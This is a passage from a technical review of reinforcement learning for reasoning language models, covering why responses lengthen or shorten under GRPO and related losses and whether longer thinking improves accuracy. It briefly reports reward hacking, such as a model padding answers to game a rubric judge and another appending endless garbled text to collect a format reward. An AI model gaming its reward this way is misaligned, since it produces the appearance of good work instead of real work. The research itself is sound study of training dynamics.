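The best argument that RL can do more concerns problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) holds that RL makes individual steps more reliable and so produces long solutions that the original model never produced. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will include a solution less than 1% of the time. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the long one 36% of the time in a single attempt. This counts as a new ability under the pass@256 test, although only the reliability of each step has changed. The effect depends on having shorter problems that use the same steps.

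Shen and colleagues saw both kinds of change in chess, where they could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat even when RL leads to new discoveries, because new mistakes cancel them out.

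None of this helps with a problem where the model never succeeds and has no easier one to learn from. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) stresses, every attempt in a group then gets the same reward, so more steps add nothing. The developer has to supply new material, such as the worked solutions used in *CoScale-RL*, many of which came from a stronger model. The team fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on several solutions per problem until it succeeded at least 5% of the time before starting RL. On a set of competition problems in combinatorics and probability, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, while a version of ScaleRL without the extra solutions reached 5.8%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model raised pass@k where RL had not. The developer of the strongest model has no such teacher, so the new material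 has to come from better pretraining or from problems whose difficulty rises gradually enough that the model can solve some of them at every stage.

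## How does response length change during training?

Longer responses increase the compute needed for each training step, and most training recipes let the model lengthen or shorten them. Responses grew throughout training in the best-known run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but shrank in other runs. In a few, the chain of thought almost disappeared.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025, and Guo and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature* that September. R1-Zero's training run is good for studying how length changes because its reward did not depend on length. The researchers skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human examples would restrict what the model tried.

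The average response to the training questions lengthened over 10,400 steps, and the *Nature* paper describes chains of thought of hundreds to thousands of tokens. Over the same steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Guo and colleagues interpret the longer responses as learned "thinking time". In their account, RL rewards correct answers and longer working produces more of them, so the model learns to work for longer. They describe the growth as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

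One external change did affect response length, though. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. Both length and accuracy then jumped, which the paper attributes to the higher limit. Part of such a jump in length can occur without any learning. Suppose that 10% of responses had been hitting the old limit and would otherwise have averaged 50,000 tokens. Raising the limit would immediately add about 1,700 tokens to the overall average, and any of those responses that now reached a correct answer would earn a reward.

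The training algorithm, GRPO, also left room for responses to grow longer. Guo and colleagues point out that Proximal Policy Optimization usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model. These penalties add up, so they may discourage long responses. With R1-Zero's penalty coefficient of 0.001 and an assumed drift of 0.1 per token, a 10,000-token response would lose one point, which is the typical reward for a correct answer. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, and DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

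The accuracy curve comes from AIME problems and the length curve from training questions. They show that accuracy and length both rose during the same run, but not that the longer responses were the more accurate ones.

### What the extra tokens contain

Much of the added text goes back over work the model has already done. Guo and colleagues mention verification, reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches. Their best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was solving

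$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The model squares both sides of the equation twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", copies out the original equation and squares both sides again, which gives a line equivalent to one it already had. The published excerpt ends before the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the backtracking and restatement helped.

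DeepSeek tracked reflection throughout the training run by counting ten words that three experts had picked as signs of it, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold. These appear to be raw counts, so if responses also became five to seven times longer, the model used these words no more often per token than before. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in arguments with or without reflection.

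The word "wait" was nearly absent from the model's responses early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at about the same time as the spikes, so longer responses may account for some of them.

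Counting these words can't distinguish useful checking from repetition, because they also occur in unproductive responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, read early rollouts from their training runs and found paragraphs that often began with "Wait", "But wait" or "Alternatively". Some responses repeated themselves and used up their tokens before giving an answer.

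### Was the behaviour there before RL?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which R1-Zero started. They gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, using R1-Zero's prompt, and looked for self-reflection with both a keyword search and a language model. They found a fair amount before any RL, including a response that contains the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other pretrained models they tested, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, also reflected in this way.

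DeepSeek's supplement suggests that the habit came from the pretraining text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Those answers probably came from ordinary models rather than reasoning models, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1.

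RL therefore seems to have made an existing habit much more common. This is compatible with "wait" being nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training, since a word that appears in only a few responses would barely show on DeepSeek's chart. When Liu and colleagues ran the finished R1-Zero on the same problems, it reflected more often than the base model, but the reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

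### Runs in which responses got shorter

In *CODEREASONER*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the average response became shorter during RL. They trained models to predict what a short Python program returns, or which input would produce a given output. Before RL, they fine-tuned the models on a stronger model's worked solutions, which left them prone to long and repetitive reasoning. Over the course of RL, the share of responses exceeding the length limit fell from about 35% to 5%, and the mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8.

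Average response length can fall because fewer responses are truncated, even if finished responses get no shorter. If finished responses use a quarter of the length limit, cutting the truncated share from 35% to 5% lowers the average from 51% of the limit to 29%.

This is less likely to explain the whole decline that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reported in April 2026, because they measured the median, which a minority of runaway responses affects much less than the mean. They trained two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 basic Python exercises with three tests each. On held-out exercises, the average share of tests passed, less a small deduction for missing code, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for Qwen and from 0.61 to 0.88 for GLM. Median length fell for both, so accuracy can rise steeply while responses get shorter. In R1-Zero, responses got longer as accuracy rose.

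The study was mainly about faulty checkers. In one set of runs, the team inverted the test results for all of a question's rollouts 10% of the time, and median length fell along a similar path. This is unsurprising, since inverting every result reverses every advantage in the group. On average, nine groups in ten still push the model the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, leaving 80% of the original push.

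The reward also favored responses that finished. A response without a code block scored −0.25, and the artificial errors never changed that penalty. Suppose three of four rollouts run out of tokens before writing any code, and the fourth writes a program that fails every test. The rewards are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0. Under the formula from the first section, the failed program gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would get under a pass-or-fail reward. Early in training, the model could therefore raise its reward just by finishing within the token limit. Plesner and colleagues consider this possible but did not measure how many responses ran out of tokens.

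### When the chain of thought disappears

A different kind of reward can remove the reasoning almost completely. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a chain of thought $z$ by

$$R=\log \pi_\theta(a^{*}\mid q,z),$$

the log-probability that the model assigns to a reference answer $a^{*}$ after reading the question $q$ and its own reasoning. This needs no checker, so it also works for proofs and open-ended answers, where an exact match is hopeless. The team compared it with an ordinary reward for correct answers on two models of 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average length of the chain of thought in tokens, including about five tokens of formatting.

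| Model and questions | Before RL | After RL, correct-answer reward | After RL, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 452 | 381 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 321 | 299 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 218 | 454 | 533 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 295 | 437 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | – | 5 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | – | 9 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | – | 17 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | – | 14 |

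With the log-probability reward, the chains of thought shortened at first on mathematics and then recovered. On tasks with long answers, they collapsed and did not recover. The models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer chains tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, on both MATH and proofs. Shorter rollouts therefore earned higher rewards from the first step, which explains the initial fall in length. A stronger drift penalty and, separately, a deduction for chains below a set length both kept the chains long but made performance worse. First fine-tuning the models to give reference answers after a chain of thought also stabilised length, but performance only matched that of fine-tuning without reasoning.

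It is still unclear why the chains recover on mathematics but not on proofs. Long chains may need more training before they become useful. As support, the paper cites an earlier experiment in which training ran about ten times longer and long answers eventually beat plain fine-tuning.

### Responses that run into the limit

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) reported strong growth in response length with another kind of reward. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a language model judged which of them a response met. Meeting a criterion added or subtracted points, depending on the criterion. The team trained Qwen3 8B on legal and financial questions with a limit of 5,000 tokens.

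Within 50 training steps, the average response grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones. By then the length limit was truncating between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run, and in one financial run the share had risen from 9% to 96%. Responses grew towards the limit with every judge the team used on these questions.

The scoring may explain the drift. A mathematics response cut off before its final answer earns nothing, but a truncated response graded against a list of criteria can keep the points for everything it has already covered. With twelve equally weighted criteria, a response that meets nine before the limit scores 0.75, while one that finishes early after meeting six scores 0.5. Writing more can therefore earn extra points, with little penalty for running over. Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation,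 and they caution that they can't distinguish useful detail from padding or exploitation of the judge in their data.

The 5,000-token limit also hides how much longer responses would have grown, because the average cannot exceed it. To find out, a developer has to raise the limit during training, as DeepSeek did once and Microsoft did in stages for MAI-Thinking-1.

The same study contains the most extreme collapse. The average response of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. The model was learning to answer medical questions from a judge that agreed with stronger judges only about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same judge still improved on its starting score, so a poor judge doesn't always cause a collapse.

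### What separates growth from decline?

The runs differ in starting length, question difficulty, reward and length limit, but only the reward has had a controlled test. On the mathematics questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the model, questions and algorithm the same, and the early dip appeared only with the log-probability rewards. On proofs, they also tried rewarding the plain probability of the reference answer instead of its logarithm, and Llama's chains stayed at about 470 tokens rather than falling to nine. However, the probability of reproducing a whole proof is so close to zero that the model learned almost nothing from this reward, so the test nearly amounts to comparing training with no training.

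Starting length appears to matter, but this is an inference. R1-Zero's responses started short and grew, while those in the two programming studies started long and shrank. The correct-answer runs in the table loosely fit this pattern, since Qwen's shorter chains doubled in length while Llama's longer ones stayed level or shrank. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, and none of these studies trained the same model from both a short and a long start.

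Starting length isn't enough to predict whether responses will get longer or shorter. Qwen3 8B wrote shorter responses after training on Python exercises in the April study and much longer ones after training on legal and financial questions in the September study. The token limits were similar, at 4,096 and 5,000, but the studies used different questions, rewards and learning rates, with the rate five times higher in September. Any of these three differences could be responsible, although the reward is a strong candidate because it changed the score a truncated response could get.

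That question difficulty affects response length is also an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. DeepSeek sorted R1-Zero's results on MATH by difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run. Later growth in length thus coincided with progress on hard problems, and the April decline occurred on basic exercises. But the table allows a small check, and its results for the correct-answer reward don't support the inference. After training, Qwen solved 56% of the MATH problems and only 38% of those in DeepScaleR, yet its chains averaged 452 tokens on MATH and 454 on DeepScaleR. Llama's were slightly shorter on the harder set. With the log-probability reward, however, both models wrote more on the harder set.

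The best evidence that the length limit affects response length is that R1-Zero's responses became sharply longer when DeepSeek doubled the limit. There was no parallel run with the old limit, but the effect is hard to doubt given the timing and the fact that a higher limit allows longer responses. A limit could plausibly also push verbose models towards shorter responses, but these studies didn't test that.

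The choice of GRPO doesn't determine whether responses grow or shrink either. R1-Zero, both programming studies and the September runs all used it, and responses grew in some and shrank in others. Other factors must therefore also affect length, alongside any length bias in GRPO, such as the one Liu and colleagues designed their Dr. GRPO variant to remove.

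## Is the growth in length better reasoning or a side effect of the training objective?

DeepSeek's researchers argued that R1-Zero's responses grew because longer working led to more correct answers, so RL reinforced it. But responses can also grow for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. A training objective that averages over each response's tokens can penalise long wrong answers too lightly. A model may lengthen its responses to fill whatever limit it has, even when this earns very little extra reward. And a habit of checking that helps on hard questions can spread to easy ones. Several of these causes can operate in the same run, so researchers can't tell from a rising length curve which one is responsible. To separate them, they have to change one part of the training at a time.

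### Selection by reward

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. Its correct attempts average 1,200 tokens and its wrong ones 1,000, so the overall average is 1,100. If training makes all the correct attempts more likely until the model succeeds 80% of the time, the average rises to 1,160, although nobody rewarded length. More generally, if an update changes the probability of each response in proportion to its reward minus the mean reward, average length changes in proportion to

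$$p\,(1-p)\,(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $p$ is the pass rate and the two $L$s are the average lengths of right and wrong attempts. Responses get longer if the right attempts are longer than the wrong ones, and shorter if they are shorter.

GRPO only compares rollouts for the same question, so the lengths of right and wrong answers have to be compared within each question too. Models tend to write more on hard questions and also fail more of them, so wrong answers can be longer overall even if longer attempts at any given question do better. On 100 grade-school mathematics questions, *R²PO* (2026) reports an average of 212 tokens for a base model's right answers and 281 for its wrong ones. Those averages mix different questions, so they don't show whether rewarding right answers would make responses longer or shorter.

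In the example, making existing attempts more likely also can't raise the average length past 1,200 tokens. R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which requires the model to generalise. If checking a result helped on some questions, the update may make checking more likely on all of them. The next batch then contains longer attempts than the last, and selection continues from there.

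An ordinary correctness reward does not penalize length, so if doubling the length raises accuracy by even half a percentage point, selection still favours the longer responses. Selection by reward could therefore explain growth in length that brings little extra accuracy.

The best evidence that selection matters comes from runs that changed only the questions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on a mix of science, chart and social-science questions, and its responses became much shorter. When they added 17,000 mathematics problems and kept the same algorithm, responses grew longer. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that mathematics requires.

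Rewards can also encourage unnecessary length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes GRPO training with a reward for chat quality that favoured long answers. An 8-billion-parameter model's average response on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a modified reward, the model still improved greatly while averaging 1,178 tokens, so most of the growth had been unnecessary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened responses almost to nothing, whereas a reward that also graded the reasoning made them grow without limit unless the researchers added a length penalty. A mathematics checker that grades only the final answer does not favour long text in this way, so these cases are a poor model for R1-Zero.

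### Where the length bias comes from

GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. Leaving clipping aside, rollout $i$ therefore moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

Each token gets a push of $\hat A_i/|o_i|$, so the push is weaker in a longer response:

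| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token with division by length | Push per token without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

A model may reach a point where it can either state its answer or write "Wait" and continue for another 900 tokens. If both choices lead to a wrong answer, training discourages stating the answer ten times as strongly as writing "Wait", so the model becomes more likely to continue. If both lead to a right answer, training encourages stating it ten times as strongly, so the model becomes more likely to stop. Without the division by response length, training encourages or discourages both choices equally. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, these equal effects cancel out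 on average and leave the model's preference unchanged.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that this account is too simple, because a longer response has more tokens as well as a larger divisor. The thousand small penalties on the long wrong answer do add up to the same −1 as the hundred larger ones on the short wrong answer. But a model can decide to continue in a single token, and the penalty on that token changes that decision. The paper also concludes, by a different argument, that GRPO favours longer responses when the advantage is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

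These two effects partly offset each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if length had nothing to do with correctness, the positive and negative pushes at each length would cancel on average. The bias has an effect when the model's situation already predicts the outcome, for example when it is stuck on a problem and will probably fail however it continues. The bias should therefore lengthen failed attempts in particular. Liu, Yin and colleagues also argue that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to a GRPO update, which keeps the effect of the bias on training fairly small.

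### What Dr. GRPO changed

Liu and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces division by each response's length with division by a constant, such as the maximum permitted number of tokens, so every token has the same weight for a given advantage. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They show that this gives a standard, unbiased estimate of how to change the weights to raise expected reward. Length can then affect the expected update only through its effect on reward.

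They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics questions with a pass-or-fail reward. Responses got longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO, and accuracy was no lower.

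The team repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra pretraining on mathematics. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, a familiar pattern that a reader could take as proof that the model was learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in length.

Other groups had also seen responses grow with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), but this doesn't rule out the bias. PPO's objective, unlike GRPO's, doesn't divide by response length, yet Liu and colleagues inspected the PPO code in five open-source projects and found that all five did the division anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every piece of text has the same fixed length and the division is harmless.

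One weakness of the experiment is that Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once. The second, dropping the standard deviation, removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. The very hard questions may well have the longest responses, so some of the reduction in length could come from this change.

### When the same division shortens responses

GSPO, the loss that computes one probability ratio for a whole response, also divides by length. Its ratio is

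$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},$$

the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tokens. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model on the mixed questions with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO does. In their set-up, a wrong answer dropped out of the update once its ratio fell below 0.998, and a right answer once its ratio rose above 1.0025. The tighter limit for wrong answers removed more of them than right ones, so right answers dominated the updates. Among right answers, the division favours short ones, and this bias is stronger than in GRPO because too few wrong answers remain to offset it.

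Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. They trained two text models on mathematics, once with GSPO and once with LUSPO. Removing the bias lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's average response by 51%, from 2,611 tokens to 3,940, and the 30-billion-parameter model's by 63%, from 6,757 to 11,014.

Accuracy rose as well. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 14.7% with LUSPO and 11.8% with GSPO, while the larger model scored 83.6% compared with 76.7%. Liu, Yin and colleagues credit the longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. That is plausible, but LUSPO also lets the model learn more from each long response in training, which could raise accuracy even if the extra length didn't help.

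### Ring-Zero blames the opposite formula

The largest study of length growth seems to contradict Dr. GRPO. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by RL straight from pretraining, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Base models write short responses, so to encourage longer ones they first used a token-level loss, which adds up the contributions of all tokens without dividing by response length. They later concluded that this loss would make responses grow without bound, and switched to a sample-level loss, which divides by response length.

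They call the growth "length inertia". They argue that a token-level loss gives more credit to longer sequences, so the model learns that writing more is a safe way to collect reward. To save compute, they tested this on a smaller version with 104 billion parameters. Responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, but reward rose only marginally. Responses also got longer on simple questions that the model already answered perfectly. When the team changed only the loss, length grew with the token-level loss and stayed flat with the sample-level loss.

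The token-level loss in Ring-Zero weights tokens in the same way as Dr. GRPO. Ring-Zero's fix is a sample-level loss that divides by response length, which is the division Dr. GRPO removes. The two explanations are easy to confuse. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes length bias to equal token weights and recommends dividing by response length, but also states that Dr. GRPO was built to remove the same bias.

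Ring-Zero's measurements are more convincing than its explanation. The checker rewards each response once, regardless of length, so extra tokens don't earn extra reward. Summing the loss over tokens does give longer responses more weight, but this applies both to correct responses, which are reinforced, and to wrong ones, which are penalized. If length were unrelated to correctness, these effects would cancel on average. In the ideal case, then, a token-level loss lengthens responses only through selection by reward, when longer attempts succeed more often.

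The situation is different if the developer credits individual tokens. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to find the first mistake in a failed response, so that the tokens before it can be rewarded. In practice, the paper sets that reward to zero to avoid "length hacking".

The comparison of length limits is also weak evidence that the loss causes the growth. A response that exceeds its limit normally fails, so a 16,000-token limit penalises long reasoning, and raising it to 32,000 removes part of that penalty. Responses could therefore double in length under any loss. The marginal gain in reward suggests that most of the extra tokens helped little, but the reward could still have favoured them because there was no penalty for length within the limit.

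In one of Ring-Zero's tests, the growth in length was clearly not reasoning. A loose format rule let the model earn its reward without ending the response properly, and it began to add endless garbled text after its answer. Length rose quickly while reward stagnated. The growth stopped when the team gave credit only to responses that ended correctly after the answer.

The direct comparison of losses is harder to dismiss, and other experiments had similar results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, found that adding a token-level loss to their recipe raised the average response length on AIME 2024 from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports consistently longer responses with DAPO's token-level loss than with GRPO and no reliable gain in accuracy, although DAPO differs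 from GRPO in other ways.

| Study | Model size | With division by length | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Dr. GRPO) | 1.5 billion | Growth continues as reward gains slow | Less growth, much shorter wrong answers |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues (GSPO) | 7 billion | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues (GSPO) | 30 billion | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |
| Tang, Cao and colleagues (Ring-Zero) | 104 billion | Flat | Growth |
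| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 5,151 tokens | 6,334 tokens |

Dr. GRPO is the exception in the table. One possible reason is that very long responses had different success rates in different experiments. Dividing by response length gives each token of a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response, so the model learns less from the choices that made the response long. If very long responses mostly fail, for instance because a small model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit, the division weakens the penalty on them and they persist. If they mostly succeed, it weakens their reinforcement and length grows more slowly. Long responses may well have failed more often for the small base model in the Dr. GRPO test than for Ring-Zero's much larger one. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses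 to the same training questions.

Dividing by response length kept responses flat in Ring-Zero, but it does not always do so. DeepSeek's published objective for R1-Zero includes this division, and R1-Zero's responses still grew by thousands of tokens. Responses also grew in the GRPO runs that Liu and colleagues used as their baseline.

### Growth on questions that supply no gradient

None of these formulas can act directly on a question the model always gets right, because all the advantages in such a degenerate group are zero. Degenerate groups can make up most of a training set. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers.

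Wu and colleagues tracked response length on questions that their model solved in every rollout at the start of training. They used no drift penalty, so these questions supplied no gradient as long as the model kept solving them. Responses to them still grew longer, whether the questions were in the training set or held out. The growth must therefore have come from what the model learned from other questions.

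Wu and colleagues counted words that often open a new stretch of reasoning, such as "wait" and "however". These became more frequent both on hard questions, where the model succeeded less than 60% of the time, and on easy ones that it always solved, though the increase was larger on the hard questions. They conclude that training on hard questions makes the model more likely to write such words in general, and that each one tends to start another passage.

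A small change in such a habit can have a large effect on length. If a model has a 20% chance of stopping after each paragraph, it will write five paragraphs on average. If training on hard questions lowers that chance to 15% on all questions, the average rises to 6.7 paragraphs, and responses to easy questions become a third longer even though no easy question contributed to the update.

The word counts are only a correlation, since some other change could have caused both the extra reasoning words and the longer responses. A separate experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that changes in length spread from one question to another. When a question was easy enough that every rollout was correct, the team cut off any rollouts that were unusually long for their group and scored them again. A response that loses its final answer this way also loses its reward, so training on the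 group then discourages excessive length. The cut affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. Yet the average response on AIME 2024, which is hard for this 1.5-billion-parameter model, was 5,151 tokens with the cut and 6,879 without it. Accuracy was about the same, at 52.2% and 51.5%. Discouraging long responses to easy questions had also shortened responses to hard ones. The experiment tested whether shorter responses spread, rather than longer ones, but both effects would work through the same shared weights.

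Wu and colleagues also saw responses to the easy questions grow during supervised fine-tuning, which does not use advantages, so the RL objective is not necessary for this kind of growth. This result is less surprising than the growth under RL, however, because a model that imitates long worked solutions will pick up their style.

Ring-Zero's growth on simple questions looks like the same phenomenon, in which case its training loss could have caused the growth only indirectly. But the measurement may be flawed, because Tang, Cao and colleagues tracked questions that the model answered perfectly within a batch, and they may have chosen these afresh at each step. If so, the set would have come to include harder questions as the model improved, and the average length would have risen even if responses to each question had stayed the same length. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing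 their set of questions at the start.

### How much growth remains without the bias?

Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much of the growth comes from length bias. In their runs, responses still grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, and it mostly removed the later growth that brought little reward. That pattern is consistent with both reward favoring longer responses and length bias adding to the growth. In the GSPO experiments, correcting the bias increased the growth, so the bias can't explain any of the growth there.

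Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, used three methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The first repeatedly fine-tuned the model on only its own correct answers, the second also lowered the probability of its wrong answers, and the third used GRPO. Response lengths stayed roughly constant with the first method. With the other two, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially.

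Part of that rise could occur because, as the model improves, its remaining failures are on harder puzzles, which may lead to longer responses. But the version trained only on correct answers also failed less often over time, and its wrong answers did not get longer. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems necessary for most of the growth on this task.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the division by length, but their comparison removes everything the model learns from wrong answers, so it doesn't isolate the division's effect. The version trained without wrong answers also solved fewer of the test puzzles (53.6%) than the version trained on both right and wrong answers (65.9%) or GRPO (71.4%). Some of the growth may therefore have come with useful learning, even if the long wrong answers themselves were useless.

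The bias does not appear to contribute much to accuracy. Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, with and without the Dr. GRPO correction. The correction lowered the AIME 2024 score from 34.0% to 33.7% with right answers and from 35.0% to 33.2% with wrong ones. The model already wrote long chains of thought before this training, so the results can't show whether the bias helps a base model develop them.

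It is still unknown how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses was useful reasoning and how much was a side effect. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by more than 60 percentage points as its responses grew, so the growth was unlikely to be only a side effect. But DeepSeek trained it with the division by length, on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and has not published a comparable run without the division.

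## Does thinking longer make answers more accurate?

R1-Zero's weights changed throughout training, so its curves can't show what length alone contributes to accuracy. With a finished model, researchers can keep the weights fixed and vary the token budget for the same questions. Many published comparisons instead sort a model's responses to one question by length, or pool responses to different questions. Only the budget comparison shows what a user gains by paying for more tokens, and the other two can give the opposite result.

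### Hard questions draw out long responses

Suppose a model usually gives short responses to easy questions and long responses to hard ones, but at either level of difficulty its long responses are right more often than its short ones.

| Questions | Short responses | Right | Long responses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
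| All | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 51 (51%) |

Among questions of equal difficulty, long responses are more accurate than short ones by five or ten points. Overall, they are less accurate by 27 points, because four fifths of them are to hard questions. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that thinking longer makes answers less accurate.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, produced this pattern with problems whose difficulty they could control. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as adding $n$ numbers or checking whether $n$ brackets nest properly, with $n$ between 2 and 500. The chance of a right answer fell with size roughly as

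$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu},$$

where $p_0$ is the chance for a problem of size zero, $p_\infty$ the floor for very large problems, and $\nu$ the size scale on which a model's accuracy decays. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. With 100 numbers to add, the smallest model therefore keeps about 2% of its initial margin above the floor and the largest 76%. Meanwhile the length of correct responses grew as a power of $n$. Longer responses went with lower accuracy, although nobody had changed a budget, because larger problems caused both. The larger models solved bigger problems, but they didn't use noticeably fewer tokens on a problem of a given size.

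Comparing several responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but errors can still make responses longer. A model that makes an early mistake may spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve the contradictions that follow, and a shorter budget would not have prevented the mistake.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of response length in two ways on the same questions, which were trivial counting problems padded with irrelevant mathematical statements. They sampled five responses per question from DeepSeek R1 and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements, accuracy dropped from about 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This drop did not appear when they set a reasoning budget in the prompt. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore arise because responses that were already going wrong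 ran longer. But the budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so the second test may have covered too narrow a range to reveal a decline.

### Cutting reasoning off, or adding "Wait"

OpenAI had not explained how it varied o1's test-time compute, but in *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues published a method that others could repeat. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model, without any RL. They shortened the model's thinking by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and lengthened it by suppressing that marker whenever the model produced it and appending "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

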